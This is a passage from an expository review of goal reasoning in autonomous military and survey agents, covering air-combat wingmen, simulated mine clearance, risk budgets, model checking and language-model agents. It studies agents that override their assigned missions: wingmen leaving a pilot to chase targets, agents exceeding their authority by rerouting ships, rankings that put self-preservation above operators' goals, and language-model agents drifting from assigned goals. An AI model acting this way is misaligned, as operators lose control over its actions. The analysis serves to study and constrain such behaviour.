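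According to Aha, the TBM changes its active goal when it receives a command from the pilot. It also changes goals by itself when it has achieved the current one, predicts that it will fail, or sees an opportunity such as a better target. For some discrepancies, it first looks for a new plan for its current goal, and it keeps that goal if it finds one. This is sensible, because the agent has no reason to depart from its orders when replanning can handle the surprise.

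A command gives the pilot more control over the TBM than anyone had over the Iver2 during a dive. But it determines only what the TBM does next, by replacing the active goal. If the pilot orders a wingman to stay close and an exposed enemy appears ten seconds later, the opportunity could trigger another change of goal. Aha describes no rule that would prevent this.

### What the air-combat trials measured

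The researchers set teams of four aircraft against each other from 100 random starting positions and played each position twice, with the sides exchanged. A team won by destroying all four opponents within 20 minutes. Against RIPR, a scripted agent designed with the help of former fighter pilots, the TBM won 165 games, lost 5 and drew 30.

In an ablation study, the TBM also played against versions of itself with simplified components. It won significantly more often than each of them, including the version with every component simplified, which it beat by 127 wins to 50.

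These results do not isolate the value of changing goals. The simplified versions still worked, and the fully simplified one won 50 times against an opponent that RIPR beat only 5 times, so much of the TBM's advantage over RIPR probably came from parts of the design that the ablations left in place.

The simplified discrepancy detector picked up only incoming missiles. With the full detector, the TBM changed its goals about five times as often, mostly because a plan was no longer going as predicted, a better target had appeared or an enemy was moving in from the side. It also won more often, so the extra changes seem to have helped, or at least any harm they did was smaller than the benefit of better detection.

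A team that destroys all its opponents wins, however often its members change goals during the battle. No human led the TBM's team in these 200 trials, so no self-generated goal could conflict with a pilot's command. If a wingman left its leader to chase a better target, this would affect the count of wins only if it made the team lose, but a pilot who had relied on that wingman for cover would judge the decision by more than whether the team won.

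Fighter pilots flew with the TBM in a separate set of simulations, each leading one to three of its aircraft. They reported that it reduced their workload and helped them complete their missions, and they generally rated it positively. Pilots are well placed to notice when a wingman strays from its task, so this is some evidence that the TBM's choices were acceptable to the people giving the orders. It is weaker evidence that the TBM would follow an order that conflicted with its own goals, because a wingman that does what the pilot wants without prompting reduces workload but also gives the pilot few occasions to overrule it.

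To test obedience directly, the experimenters could have the pilot order a wingman to hold its position and then send an easy target past it. They would record whether and when the wingman left, and count leaving against it even if it shot the target down. In other trials, the pilot would release the wingman before the target appeared, so that an agent that ignored every target would not get full marks.

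## Responding only to surprises that threaten the mission: simulated mine clearance

An easy target flying past may surprise a wingman without stopping it from holding its position. Michael Cox, Sravya Kondrakunta and colleagues at Wright State University in Ohio built agents that form a new goal only when a surprise threatens their current goals. *Problem Recognition, Explanation and Goal Formulation* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues, 2019) reserves the word "problem" for a discrepancy that an agent has to deal with to meet its goals. For example, unexpected loud music is a problem for a roommate who is studying for an exam but not for one who is doing laundry.

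The agents run on MIDCA (the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture), an open-source program that perceives, plans, acts and manages goals. A second program, Meta-AQUA, supplies the explanations. It was originally built to explain why characters in a story behave unexpectedly, but here it works from the vehicle's observations instead of a story.

### A shipping lane with two minefields

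Clearing a whole harbor of mines is slow and expensive, so navies typically clear only a shipping lane, called a Q-route. In the simulation, an underwater vehicle named Remus has three mission goals: clear the mines in green area one (GA1) of the lane, clear those in green area two (GA2), and return to its launch point. Remus expects mines only in the green areas, but the experimenters also placed them in the rest of the lane and in the water that Remus crosses to reach it. Any mine outside the green areas is therefore a discrepancy, but only those in the lane endanger the ships that will use it.

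### When a discrepancy becomes a problem

Let s be the state the agent observes, x the state it expected, and Ĝ its agenda, meaning the set of goals it has yet to achieve. A discrepancy d is a problem if

- d is true in s but not in x;
- d restricts some goal g in Ĝ, which means that no plan can achieve g without first eliminating d;
- an explanation traces d to a root cause ω, and ω is not itself a goal in Ĝ.

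The second condition makes goal formation depend on the mission, whereas in Aha's general model the operator's goal was not an input to that step. Under this definition, the same mine with the same explanation can lead to a new goal with one set of orders but not with another.

If the discrepancy is a problem, the agent adds a new goal g′ to its agenda:

Ĝ′ = Ĝ ∪ {g′}

The mission goals stay on the agenda, so the agent can return to them. Kondrakunta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a general definition of a good agenda, so the formalism does not determine which goal should come first.

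The second condition is also hard to check literally, because a program would have to rule out every possible sequence of actions to establish that no plan exists. The researchers' program instead matches the situation against explanation patterns.

### Following one pattern

An explanation pattern is a template that links an observation to its possible causes. The researchers wrote this scenario's patterns by hand. The one for mines, Mine-XP, has three parts.

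| Part of the pattern | Content in Mine-XP |
|---|---|
| The surprise to explain | The vehicle detects a mine |
| What else must be true | The vehicle is at a certain location, which must be in the Q-route |
| The supposed cause | An enemy exists, its submarine was at that location, and it laid mines |

If Remus finds a mine on its way to GA1, before entering the lane, MIDCA registers a discrepancy because the plan did not predict a mine there. Meta-AQUA compares the detection with the first part of each stored pattern, and Mine-XP matches. It then checks the second part of Mine-XP, which fails because the mine is outside the Q-route. Without an explanation, the agent does not treat the mine as a problem, so it forms no goal and continues with its plan.

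Remus later finds another mine between GA1 and GA2, at a point in the lane that the researchers call location-e. This time both parts match. Meta-AQUA fills in the template with the actual vehicle and location, and the agent looks through the causes for something it can act on. A "removal" function then turns an actor or object into the goal of eliminating it. In the worked example, the root cause is

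mine-at(location-e) ∧ in-qroute(location-e)

and the new goal is ¬mine-at(location-e), a state with no mine at that point. Remus makes a plan to clear the mine, with GA2 still on its agenda.

Elsewhere, the paper traces the same pattern back to the minelayer and arrives at a different goal, to apprehend the enemy ship. Both goals respond to the threat, but the first takes Remus a short way off its route, while pursuing the ship could take it out of the harbor.

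### Whose goal the mine threatens

A strict reading of the formal definition would also exclude the mine at location-e. Remus can clear GA2 and go home with that mine still in place, as one agent in the experiment did. The mine threatens the ships, whose safe passage is the reason for the mission but not one of the vehicle's three goals. Whoever wrote the Q-route into Mine-XP supplied the connection between the mine and the mission.

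Wilson and Aha describe an earlier version of this agent as checking whether a violated expectation threatens its current goal. That was the aim, but in the mine example the program checks for a threat to the commander's purpose, as understood by the person who wrote the pattern.

This narrows the difference from ARTUE. Kondrakunta and colleagues, who include ARTUE's co-creator Matthew Molineaux, object that ARTUE explained every discrepancy and had no formal basis for deciding which ones called for a response. A principle such as

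(mine-at x) → (cleared x)

would indeed send Remus after every mine it met, whatever its mission. But an expert could add (in-qroute x) to the condition, and the principle would then pick out the same mines as Mine-XP.

In principle, the formal definition could do more than either of these. If the agenda included the goal that the ships cross safely, a program that could apply the definition would infer that a mine in their path is a problem. It would infer the same about a sunken barge, and if the commander moved the lane, it would treat different mines as problems without anyone rewriting a pattern.

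The test also applies only when the agent forms a goal. Kondrakunta and colleagues point out that if the Q-route moved during the mission, Remus would probably no longer need to clear the old one. They suggest adding monitors that check whether a goal is still justified. Without them, the agent could keep pursuing a goal that was subordinate when formed but no longer has a purpose.

### Clearing every mine or only the dangerous ones

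The experiment compared three agents. The GDA agent cleared the green areas and any unexpected mine that it recognized as a problem. The "eager" agent cleared every mine it encountered, and the baseline agent ignored all unexpected mines. Six ships then tried to cross the harbor, starting between 0 and 2 seconds of simulated time after Remus. The researchers tested three densities of mines and counted the ships that crossed safely, averaging ten runs for each scenario.

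With no head start, few ships survived with either agent. With a head start of half a second or one second, the GDA agent's average lead over the eager agent was small, because the eager agent had few harmless mines to waste time on at low density. At medium and high densities, the GDA agent saved two more of the six ships. Head starts longer than 1.5 seconds made no difference, because both agents had completed their planned tasks by then.

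Unlike ARTUE's trials, this experiment included a self-generated goal that was clearly a mistake, which was to clear mines outside the lane. Doing so earned nothing and took time from the mission, and the eager agent lost ships as a result. The score could therefore show when an agent responded to too many surprises. The GDA agent avoided the mistake because its pattern and the score both excluded mines outside the lane.

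The GDA agent delayed one of its orders. After one second, the baseline agent had cleared both green areas, while the GDA agent had cleared only part of GA2 because it had stopped for mines on the way. A commander who wanted the ships to get through would probably approve of the delay. But if divers were due to start work in GA2 at that moment, the delay would be a failure that a count of ships would not show.

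Kondrakunta and colleagues also tried the method in a simulated workplace, where an agent introduces policies and employees may object with an intensity from 1 to 100. The GDA agent treats an objection as a problem only if its intensity is at least 35. An eager agent that negotiated over every objection was slightly ahead for a while but ran out of money after 140 policies, and its reputation then fell. The simulation's formula for damage also changes at 35. Ignoring an objection of intensity 34 lowers the agent's reputation by 0.34 points, while ignoring one of 35 lowers it by 0.70 and one of 100 by 15. The GDA agent did well partly because its designers had given it the threshold at which ignoring an objection starts to do more damage.

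### Chasing the minelayer

An agent may have several possible goals in response to a real threat. In *Case-Based Explanations and Goal Specific Resource Estimations*, Gogineni, Kondrakunta and colleagues (2020) gave their agent, GATAR, seven patterns with up to three goals each. If an enemy ship has laid a ring of mines, for example, GATAR can try to apprehend the ship, clear the mines or move the freight ships to another lane.

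To choose a goal, GATAR first discards any that would take more resources than it has left. From the highest-priority goals that remain, it picks the one that needs the fewest resources. The researchers wrote the priority and resource functions by hand and gave priority to waters that the freight ships would cross.

The experiment compared GATAR with an agent that formed the same kinds of goals but chose among them at random, and with one that formed no new goals. Each of the ten scenarios had ten freight ships, which left between 0 and 200 seconds after Remus. When the ships left at the same time as Remus, about 17 percent of them got through for every agent. GATAR's results improved as the delay grew to 150 seconds, and ended well above those of the other two agents.

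The random agent did slightly worse with a 50-second head start than with none, because in some scenarios it went after the enemy before clearing GA1. Its results fell again at 200 seconds, when it used resources to catch the enemy instead of clearing mines. This is direct evidence that self-generated goals can displace a mission. The enemy was a plausible cause of the threat, and catching it is the kind of goal an agent should form under this method. Checking for a threat can stop an agent from responding to harmless surprises, but the agent must still rank its goals sensibly to keep its response in proportion.

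GATAR's ranking can also go wrong because it checks separately whether Remus has enough power for each goal. Suppose Remus has power for ten hours, a chase would take six and clearing GA2 would take five. Remus has enough power for either goal but not both. If the chase had the higher priority, GATAR would choose it, and Remus would run out of power before it finished clearing GA2. In these trials the priorities favored the shipping lane, which made that less likely.

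GATAR could also reroute the ships if it estimated that the lane held too many mines. This may well have saved ships, but many commanders would want to make that decision themselves. The trials measured only how many ships arrived, so they could not penalize an agent for exceeding its authority.

### Threats without an explanation

In the 2019 design, Remus forms no new goal when a surprise matches no pattern, just as it forms none when a surprise is harmless. If a sunken barge blocks the lane and nobody has written a pattern for barges, Remus continues to GA2. The method is weakest against new kinds of threat, even though handling the unforeseen is the main reason to let an agent form its own goals.

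An explanation can also be wrong. Kondrakunta and colleagues assumed that exactly one pattern would match each problem, but GATAR's patterns overlap. If GATAR detects a single apparent mine in an area that should be clear, a fishing vessel may have laid it, a tide may have moved it, the sensor may be faulty or the object may not be a mine. The first explanation can lead GATAR to pursue a fishing crew, and the third to recalibrate its sensor. GATAR chooses among the explanations by Bayesian inference, updating the probability of each as evidence comes in. It also adds the supposed causes to its expectations, so that evidence against the explanation shows up as a new discrepancy.

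This helps if the evidence arrives in time, but the likeliest explanation is not always the safest one to act on. Suppose an object in the lane has a 70 percent chance of being harmless and a 30 percent chance of being a mine that would sink a ship. If the agent acts on the likeliest explanation, it leaves the object there. Let C be the cost of clearing it and L the loss if a ship sinks. Clearing it is worthwhile when

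0.3L > C

so the agent should clear it unless doing so costs at least 30 percent as much as losing the ship.

Some surprises matter to a commander without threatening the stated goal. Mines outside the lane are harmless to ships that stay in it, but they show that someone has laid mines, and they could become dangerous if the ships changed course. The 2019 agent forms no goal to report these mines. Under the same rule, ARTUE's cargo ship would sail past the sinking vessel in Iceberg. A standing order to report every mine would easily cover the first case. GATAR has something close to this, a pattern that includes the goal of reporting an aircraft that has laid mines.

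### Surveying fish instead of mines

Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues (2021), in *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies*, moved the work to a simulated fish survey in part of Gray's Reef, a marine sanctuary off the coast of Georgia. The agent had 600 time steps to search 25 cells for "hot-spots", which are cells with many tagged fish. Remoras, fish that attach themselves to larger animals and underwater vehicles, could slow the agent's vehicle, with each one halving its speed. The agent could form a goal to remove a remora, which it did by flying backward.

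The researchers tested three search methods in 300 trials each. Agents that ignored the remoras found between 14 and 19 percent of the hot-spots, depending on the method. Agents that could form goals to remove the remoras found between 37 and 57 percent. These self-generated goals served the survey because a vehicle slowed by remoras covers less ground.

But responding to a discrepancy is not always worthwhile, so the researchers built an agent called ASGO (Agents that Select Goal Operations). When a discrepancy prevents ASGO from pursuing its current goal, it identifies the survey goal it would choose next and a new goal that responds to the discrepancy. It responds only if the discrepancy also affects the next survey goal. For example, a remora slows the vehicle everywhere, so ASGO removes it. If an obstruction blocks the way to one cell but not to another, ASGO leaves it alone and surveys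 the other cell.

Of the comparison agents, "select-first" always preferred to choose another survey goal, and "formulate-first" always preferred to form a goal in response to the discrepancy. Each agent ran 100 trials with a single hot-spot to find, so the published rates correspond to the following numbers of successful trials.

| Disturbances | Select-first | Formulate-first | ASGO |
|---|---|---|---|
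| Remoras and currents | 62 | 67 | 84 |
| Remoras, currents and blockades | 54 | 65 | 79 |

The mine clearance simulation is a better test than most in this line of work of whether an agent keeps its self-chosen goals subordinate to its mission. It includes some surprises that the agent should respond to and others that it should ignore, and the score depends only on the assigned survey.

ASGO's rule still leaves out the time remaining. Kondrakunta and colleagues note that near the end of a mission it may be better to survey one more cell slowly than to remove a remora. If T steps remain and removal takes r steps, the vehicle can cover as much ground as it would in T/2 steps at full speed with the remora attached, or in T − r steps without it. Removal pays only when

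T − r > T/2, or T > 2r

If removal takes 20 steps, the agent should leave the remora in place once 40 or fewer steps remain. ASGO's rule would still have the agent remove it if there were enough time, because the remora affects every survey goal.

All these mine-clearance and survey results come from simulations. The team regularly sends real underwater vehicles to Gray's Reef, but as of 2021 it controlled them with conventional methods and had not yet tried GDA on them in the field.

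### Mission goals at the bottom of the ranking

The group's later rules give an agent more reasons to form a goal. In *Agent Goal Management Using Goal Operations* (Kondrakunta, Gogineni and Cox, 2022), the agent estimates how badly a discrepancy affects its goals, how badly it affects the vehicle's condition, and how often it is likely to recur. If any of these estimates is high and resources are sufficient, the agent gives priority to forming a new goal. It also treats any new type of discrepancy as high-risk. An agent with these rules would be much less likely to ignore the sunken barge, but it could also interrupt its mission for something new but harmless, or for a minor problem that recurs often.

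If all the effects are low, the agent may have to choose between continuing with a selected goal and changing to another. When the two goals are of different types, it gives priority to crisis goals, then to goals that preserve itself or its resources, and last to the "achievement" goals that people have given it. The resource check gives the mission some protection, but the agent treats its resources as sufficient if it can achieve more than 85 percent of its goals. With 20 goals, it could expect to miss two and still pass the check, even if one of them was the goal its operator had sent it out to achieve.

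## Limits set in advance: risk budgets and model checking

Aha, who had helped create ARTUE, wrote in 2018 that goal reasoning is "inherently dangerous if not properly constrained," in an article that otherwise recommends it. Aha asked how to ensure that an agent's decisions to change its objectives stay consistent with the intent of its operator or command, and called for guarantees that hold both under direct oversight and when the agent acts alone. Such guarantees are hard to give because nobody can predict every situation in a complex environment. They are even harder to give if the agent learns during its mission, because it then keeps changing the models it reasons with.

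An agent may have to disobey an order to stay consistent with its operator's intent. Aha also wants some agents to be able to object to a command or reject it, and calls them rebel agents. Suppose an underwater vehicle detects mines in a channel that its operator believes is clear. An operator who orders the vehicle through the channel would probably want it to refuse, but a guarantee of obedience would rule that out. The guarantee therefore has to refer to what the operator wants, which is much harder to state formally than the wording of an order.

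Aha's group had already built a system with narrower guarantees, the Situated Decision Process, which coordinates a team of air and ground robots after a natural disaster. One component chooses the goals, and another generates a controller for each vehicle from a specification in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen. The controller provably satisfies its specification, which can ensure, for example, that a vehicle has enough fuel for a goal before it sets out. The guarantee covers how a vehicle carries out a goal, but it does not address Aha's question of whether the operator would have wanted that goal.

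A version of the system called GRIM also attached limits to its goals. In a simulated search for a missing VIP, the uncertainty about each area had to fall below a set level by a deadline. GRIM dropped a goal that broke its limit and tried to repair one that was only behind schedule. Such a deadline prevents the endless postponement that ARTUE's ranking allowed, but it can also end a goal too early, since a search for survivors is often worth finishing late.

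### Choosing a whole sequence of goals

Wilson and Aha addressed limits in their 2021 model, in which the agent plans which tasks to do, and in what order, for the rest of the mission. Mathematicians call this an orienteering problem, after the sport in which competitors visit scattered checkpoints.

Each task T has a reward r(T) and several costs cᵢ(T), such as time and risk, and the operator sets a budget Bᵢ for each cost. From all the tasks available, the agent picks a subset and an order that

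maximize Σ r(T)

subject to Σ cᵢ(T) < Bᵢ for every cost i

where the sums run over the chosen tasks and the costs include the journeys between them. The costs also depend on timing. Surveying a region is riskier while a ferry is crossing it than an hour later, so the order of the tasks can decide whether a plan fits its budgets.

Comparing whole sequences of surveys can earn more than ranking regions by value. For example, a vehicle might have four hours to survey a large region that takes three hours and is worth 10 points, and two small regions that take an hour and three quarters each and are worth 6 points each. An agent that starts with the most valuable region earns 10 points and has too little time left for another. An agent that compares whole sequences surveys the two small regions and earns 12. Wilson and Aha's agent can also plan to survey a quarter, half or three quarters of a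 region, which gives it more ways to use leftover time.

Budgets can also set deadlines of a kind that ARTUE's intensities could not express. But a budget only limits how much the agent uses. Every task in this scheme is optional, including those the operator cares about most, and the agent's only incentive to complete a task is the points it earns. If the operator needs the large region and has given it 10 points, thinking that was generous, the agent will still leave it out.

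### Two vehicles in Boston Harbor

Wilson and Aha tested the model in a simulation of a one-kilometer square of Boston Harbor. Two underwater vehicles had to survey three regions for objects that looked like mines, then return to scan each one they found. They could also surface to send a message to their operators, gather more data on a passing vessel, or loiter. Loitering brought no reward, but it let a vehicle wait until a danger had passed.

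The danger came from two surface vessels. Some crossed the area on a fixed heading, as a ferry would, while others wandered from one random point to another like a pleasure boat. An underwater vehicle incurred risk whenever a surface vessel came within 150 meters, at a rate that rose in a straight line as the distance d shrank:

risk per second = 100 × (1 − d/150)

The mission's budget was four hours and 1,000 units of risk. Risk accumulates at a rate that rises from 0 at 150 meters to 100 units per second at the point of contact. At 75 meters the rate is 50 units per second, which would use up the entire risk budget in 20 seconds.

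A vessel that passes by is close for only part of the time, so it helps to add up the risk over the whole pass. For a vehicle that stays still while a vessel goes by in a straight line at 5 meters per second (about 10 knots), the rule gives these totals:

| Closest approach | Risk from one pass |
|---|---|
| 0 m | 3,000 |
| 75 m | 1,610 |
| 100 m | 950 |
| 120 m | 470 |

One pass at a little under 100 meters would use up the risk budget for all four hours, so an agent could stay within it only by keeping well away from traffic.

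Four agents could change their goals, and each used a different method to search for a good sequence of tasks. The most relevant here used GRASP, the Greedy Randomized Adaptive Search Procedure. It picks a task at random, inserts it in the plan where it uses the least additional budget, and repeats until no more tasks fit the budgets. Then it tries to replace tasks in the plan with omitted ones that earn more. The other three methods imitate natural selection, ants and bees.

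Wilson and Aha compared these agents with two whose goals were fixed. Both started with a GRASP plan. One never changed its plan, while the other could replan but could not change its goals or their order. Every agent played the same five random variations of the mission.

The agent that never replanned earned the most reward, but it exceeded the risk budget because it ignored the surface vessels. The replanning agent with fixed goals had the same problem to a lesser degree. Of the four agents that could change their goals, only the GRASP version kept its average risk within the budget of 1,000, and it earned the second-lowest reward of all six agents. The other three exceeded the budget and still earned less than the agent that never replanned.

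The three agents that used GRASP offer the most informative comparison because they differed mainly in what they could change after the start. Among them, freedom to change goals was associated with less risk and less reward. Wilson and Aha suspect that the reward fell because moving vessels kept invalidating plans before the vehicles could finish them. The agents reconsidered their goals at least every three minutes, or at least 80 times in a four-hour mission, so they had many chances to abandon a half-finished task. With five trials per agent, though, a few unlucky encounters could have shifted the averages substantially.

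### Why the budget did not hold

The inequality in the optimization looks like a firm limit, but it applies to the costs that the planner predicts. If ĉ is the predicted risk of a task and c the risk the vehicle actually incurs, the planner ensures that

Σ ĉ(T) < 1,000

and the operator wants

Σ c(T) < 1,000

A plan that meets its constraint keeps the vehicle within its budget only if the predictions are accurate or err on the side of caution. Suppose the planner expects a boat to pass at 120 meters and allows 470 units for the encounter, but the boat turns and passes at 75 meters, which uses 1,610. Although the plan met its constraint, the vehicle exceeded its budget by more than half in a single encounter.

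The simulation gave the vehicles the exact position, heading and speed of every surface vessel, so poor sensing did not cause the result. But the vehicles did not know where a wandering vessel would turn next. Wilson and Aha leave the causes of the result to later work, but their set-up suggests that timing contributed. A new round of goal reasoning began when a vehicle was out of position, when it found a new object, or when three minutes had passed, but not when a boat changed course. A boat moving at 5 meters per second crosses the 300-meter width of the danger zone in one minute, so it could enter and leave between two scheduled rounds.

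Quicker reactions alone would not have solved this. A vehicle as slow as the Iver2 needs about 50 seconds to move 100 meters out of a boat's path, and the boat covers 250 meters in that time. The vehicle would have to start moving while the boat was still well outside the zone, when the risk rule counts no risk. A planner could allow for this by planning for 500 units of risk, say, and keeping 500 in reserve for surprises. It would then decline some tasks that it could have completed safely, and a bad enough run of encounters could still exhaust the reserve.

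Time is easier to budget than risk because a vehicle can stop working and go home when its time is nearly up. It cannot undo risk it has already taken, and even if it does nothing, it may incur more if a boat approaches.

Even the GRASP agent was shown to stay within its risk budget only on average, whereas an operator who sets a limit usually means it to apply to every mission. With a budget of 1,000, for example, five missions with risks of 200, 300, 400, 500 and 3,000 would average 880, which is within the budget, although the vehicles took three times the permitted risk in the last one.

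Unlike ARTUE's trials, the experiment reported the mission score separately from violations of a limit. The agent that never changed its goals earned the highest reward of the six, but it broke a condition the operator had set. So an agent with fixed goals can also depart from its operator's priorities, if those priorities include staying out of danger. The results don't show whether the GRASP agent dropped the right tasks. Two agents with equal rewards and equal risk could have skipped quite different regions, and an operator might accept one choice but not the other.

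### Planning with a model checker

A second approach is to try to prove that bad plans cannot occur. Bride, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *GRAVITAS*, describe a system for the REMUS-100, an underwater vehicle that must survey for long periods with little outside contact. Several of the system's developers work for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. The system plans with a model checker, a program that engineers normally use to look for faults in hardware and software by searching every state a system can reach.

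The system represents a mission as a goal task network. Each task or goal e in the network is a triple

e = ⟨Eₑ, gₑ, τₑ⟩

Eₑ is the set of smaller tasks and goals inside e. The guard gₑ is a condition on the state that determines when a task may begin or when a goal counts as achieved. The function τₑ gives the resulting state. For example, a move to waypoint 4 has no smaller parts. Its guard requires the vehicle to have enough energy and not to have visited the waypoint yet. Its function changes the vehicle's position, marks the waypoint as visited and subtracts the energy used. A survey consists of several such moves, and the mission consists of surveys.

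Bride and colleagues translate the network into the language of a model checker called PAT, which checks whether the model can reach a state in which the mission is complete. If it can, PAT returns a sequence of steps that leads there as the plan. If it cannot, no plan exists within the model. Most planners search selectively to save time, so they can miss a plan that exists.

When several plans would work, PAT picks the one with the highest value of Λ, a variable that puts rewards and resources on a single scale. Surveying a position increases Λ and using energy reduces it. In the worked example, the reward for reaching the recovery point is far greater than the rewards for all the survey positions combined, so a vehicle short of energy will almost always go to the recovery point rather than continue surveying.

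An operator can override this by naming a set of critical positions. A sequence that misses one of them does not count as a plan, however high its value of Λ. For example, the operator could mark the channel that a troop ship will use at noon, and the vehicle would survey it even if doing so prevented its own recovery. No mechanism in ARTUE or its successors protects part of a mission this firmly, though SapaReplan's hard goals come closest. The protection depends on the operator knowing before the dive which positions are critical, and on the vehicle having enough energy to reach them. If the vehicle lacks the energy, PAT reports that no plan exists, and someone must have decided in advance what the vehicle should do then.

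### A conflict between reporting and hiding

The same search can show whether two goals are compatible. In Bride and colleagues' example, the vehicle has finished its survey and must report the results. It can send them by sound to a nearby friendly ship, or surface and use a satellite. No friendly ship is in range, but a hostile one is, and the vehicle also has the goal of avoiding it.

PAT receives both goals as one condition, that the vehicle has reported and has not surfaced near the hostile ship. It searches every sequence of the available actions and finds none that satisfies the condition. ARTUE would have ranked the two goals, so the vehicle would either surface beside the enemy or stay silent. Bride and colleagues instead add a task to the model, moving away from the hostile ship before reporting. PAT then finds a plan that achieves both goals.

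Before the vehicle acted on either goal, PAT established that the two conflicted. The designers solved the problem by identifying what was missing and adding it. Detecting the conflict was valuable in itself, because the Iver2 agent could not check whether a retreat and a survey could both succeed.

When there are many goals, the system also has to find out which ones conflict. It splits the list in half and tests each half. If one half is impossible by itself, the search continues there. If both halves are possible separately, the conflict must involve goals from each, so the system shrinks one half while holding the other fixed, then does the reverse. Suppose the goals are to survey, report, avoid the hostile ship and save fuel. Surveying and reporting are compatible, and so are avoiding the ship and saving fuel. The method then reduces the two halves to reporting and avoiding the ship,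 the smallest set that cannot succeed together. It does not determine which of these goals should give way, so the agent still needs the operator's rewards or list of critical goals to decide.

Bride and colleagues also used PAT to check the planning model itself. They proved that no plan it can generate would make the vehicle hit an obstacle, run out of battery during the mission, or surface within three units of distance of a hostile vessel.

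All of them concern safety, but temporal logic could also express a form of subordination. With □ for "always" and ◇ for "eventually", a designer could require

□(survey interrupted → ◇ survey resumed)

so that every interruption ends with the vehicle back at work. A check of this condition would expose a model in which the vehicle could hide forever. "Eventually" is a weak promise to a commander with a deadline, however, and the designer would need to add a clock to the model to require that the survey resume within an hour.

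### The cost of searching everything

Exhaustive search becomes slow as missions grow. Bride and colleagues ran PAT on the small computer that a customized REMUS-100 carries. In the simpler test, PAT planned only the order of the survey areas. In the detailed test, it also planned the entry and exit points for each area.

| Survey areas | Order only | Order, entry and exit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.005 s | 0.14 s |
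| 3 | 0.01 s | 3.20 s |
| 4 | 0.03 s | 40.26 s |
| 5 | 0.16 s | 290.70 s |

Going from two areas to five made the detailed problem take about 2,000 times longer to solve, mostly because there were many more possibilities. If a vehicle could enter each area at any of four corners, two areas would give 2 × 4² = 32 combinations of order and entry point, and five would give 120 × 4⁵, or nearly 123,000, before counting the choice of exits. The REMUS-100 cruises at 5.4 kilometers per hour, so it would travel about 440 meters during the longest of these searches.

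Bride and colleagues therefore reserve model checking for decisions such as which areas to survey, and leave the detailed path to faster methods without guarantees. They also describe a way to use a fast, unverified planner. The planner proposes a plan, and PAT follows that plan through the verified model. If the plan breaks a rule, PAT rejects it and the planner proposes another. Checking one plan is much quicker than searching all of them. An accepted plan has the same guarantee as one that PAT made, though it may not be the best available. The check does not depend on how the planner works, so it could in principle screen proposals from an agent like ARTUE, if someone had written the rules and the model.

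### A survey against the current

GRAVITAS then carried out one simulated survey. The vehicle started with 60,000 units of energy and three areas to cover, worth 22,807, 31,313 and 51,918 points. Strong opposing currents arose at random and doubled its energy use while they lasted.

Surveying the first area should have taken 14,400 units of energy but took 23,284 because of a current. Without identifying the cause, the system raised its estimate of energy use by 62 percent, determined that it could no longer complete all three areas, and kept the more valuable of the two that remained. During the second survey, it detected that it had covered the whole area before the last pass, so it skipped that pass and reached the recovery point safely.

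Given the rewards, giving up an area to be sure of getting home was the right choice, and in that sense the change of goal followed the operator's priorities. But the estimate behind it was too pessimistic. The system forecast that the second survey would take 27,216 units, and it took 17,411. Without the 62 percent increase, the forecast would have been 16,800, close to the actual figure, so it may have been possible to survey the third area as well.

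The run shows that the parts of the system work together, but it had no comparison agent. Its surprises concerned energy, so the conflict between reporting and hiding did not arise.

### What the proof leaves out

Bride and colleagues write that the vehicle's new plan had a formal guarantee of meeting the mission requirements, although no human had reviewed it. Such a guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model. PAT had proved that no plan from the model would exhaust the battery if the model's figures for energy use were right, but on the first survey the vehicle used 62 percent more energy than they predicted. If the original plan had called for 50,000 of the 60,000 units and the current had lasted all day, the vehicle would have needed about 81,000. It got home because the system monitored its energy and changed the plan in time, not because of the proof, which did not account for the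 current.

The model differs from real conditions at sea in other ways. In the published example, a move takes the vehicle from one waypoint to the next in a single step, and the obstacle rule compares the vehicle's position with the positions of obstacles. A move through an obstacle halfway between two waypoints would therefore not violate the rule. A separate program then turns the waypoints into a smooth curve that the vehicle can steer. Bride and colleagues have not verified this translation but plan to formalize it later. The rule about hostile vessels covers only those the model records as hostile. If the sonar misses a hostile ship or the software labels it as friendly, the vehicle can surface beside it without breaking any rule.

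The model can also contain plain mistakes. In the code that Bride and colleagues print for a move, the guard requires the remaining energy to be at least the distance, but the move uses the distance multiplied by a consumption rate. With 150 units left, a distance of 100 and a rate of 2, the guard would permit a move that takes 200. Model checking is good at finding this kind of mistake, but only if someone has written a rule that the mistake violates. Here, a rule that energy must never fall below zero would fail at once.

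*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides the case for trusting a system into claims, evidence, and an argument that links the evidence to the claims. A proof is about the strongest evidence there is, but it only covers a model. The argument that the sea will behave like the model has to come from trials and measurements, and it is weakest in the unforeseen situations for which people want goal reasoning and for which Aha demanded guarantees.

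### Agents without a written list of goals

Both approaches rely on people having written down the tasks an agent can choose, and agents built on language models have no such list. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) argues that these agents create and reprioritize subgoals for each command, and in doing so reinterpret what the commander meant. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) used AI players in a wargame about a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The players avoided war while they set their own agendas, but nuclear weapons were used once one side had the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its terms. The assigned goal may thus have been more dangerous than the self-chosen ones, although League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and measured escalation, not whether the players kept to their assignments. *Inherited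 Goal Drift* (2026) measured whether agents kept to an assigned goal in a simulation of stock trading. Recent agents did so under pressure, but often abandoned the goal after reading the record of a weaker agent that had already strayed. A military version of this test would first need a way to recognize straying, because, as Richard and colleagues point out, an agent that reorders its priorities in response to new intelligence looks the same from outside as one that has misread its commander's intent.

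## The objection that a good planner needs no separate goal-setting component

Paredes and Ruml argued in 2017 that an agent with only one objective, and so no goals to reorder, could do the work for which the NRL group had built a separate goal-setting component. McKenney and Ruml extended the argument to a naval task in 2023. In their design, a person assigns a cost to every event that matters, and the agent tries to keep the total cost as low as possible throughout the mission. If breaking off a voyage to protect another ship would give the lowest total cost, a good planner should find that course. The agent's objective would stay the same, although an observer might say that its goal had changed.

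Paredes and Ruml accept that such tasks may require reasoning about goals, and dispute only that this reasoning needs its own component. McKenney and Ruml assign the four steps of GDA to other parts of the agent. A belief state, which records the situations still possible given everything the agent has observed, handles discrepancy detection and explanation. The costs and the planner handle goal formulation and goal management.

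### Hindsight optimization

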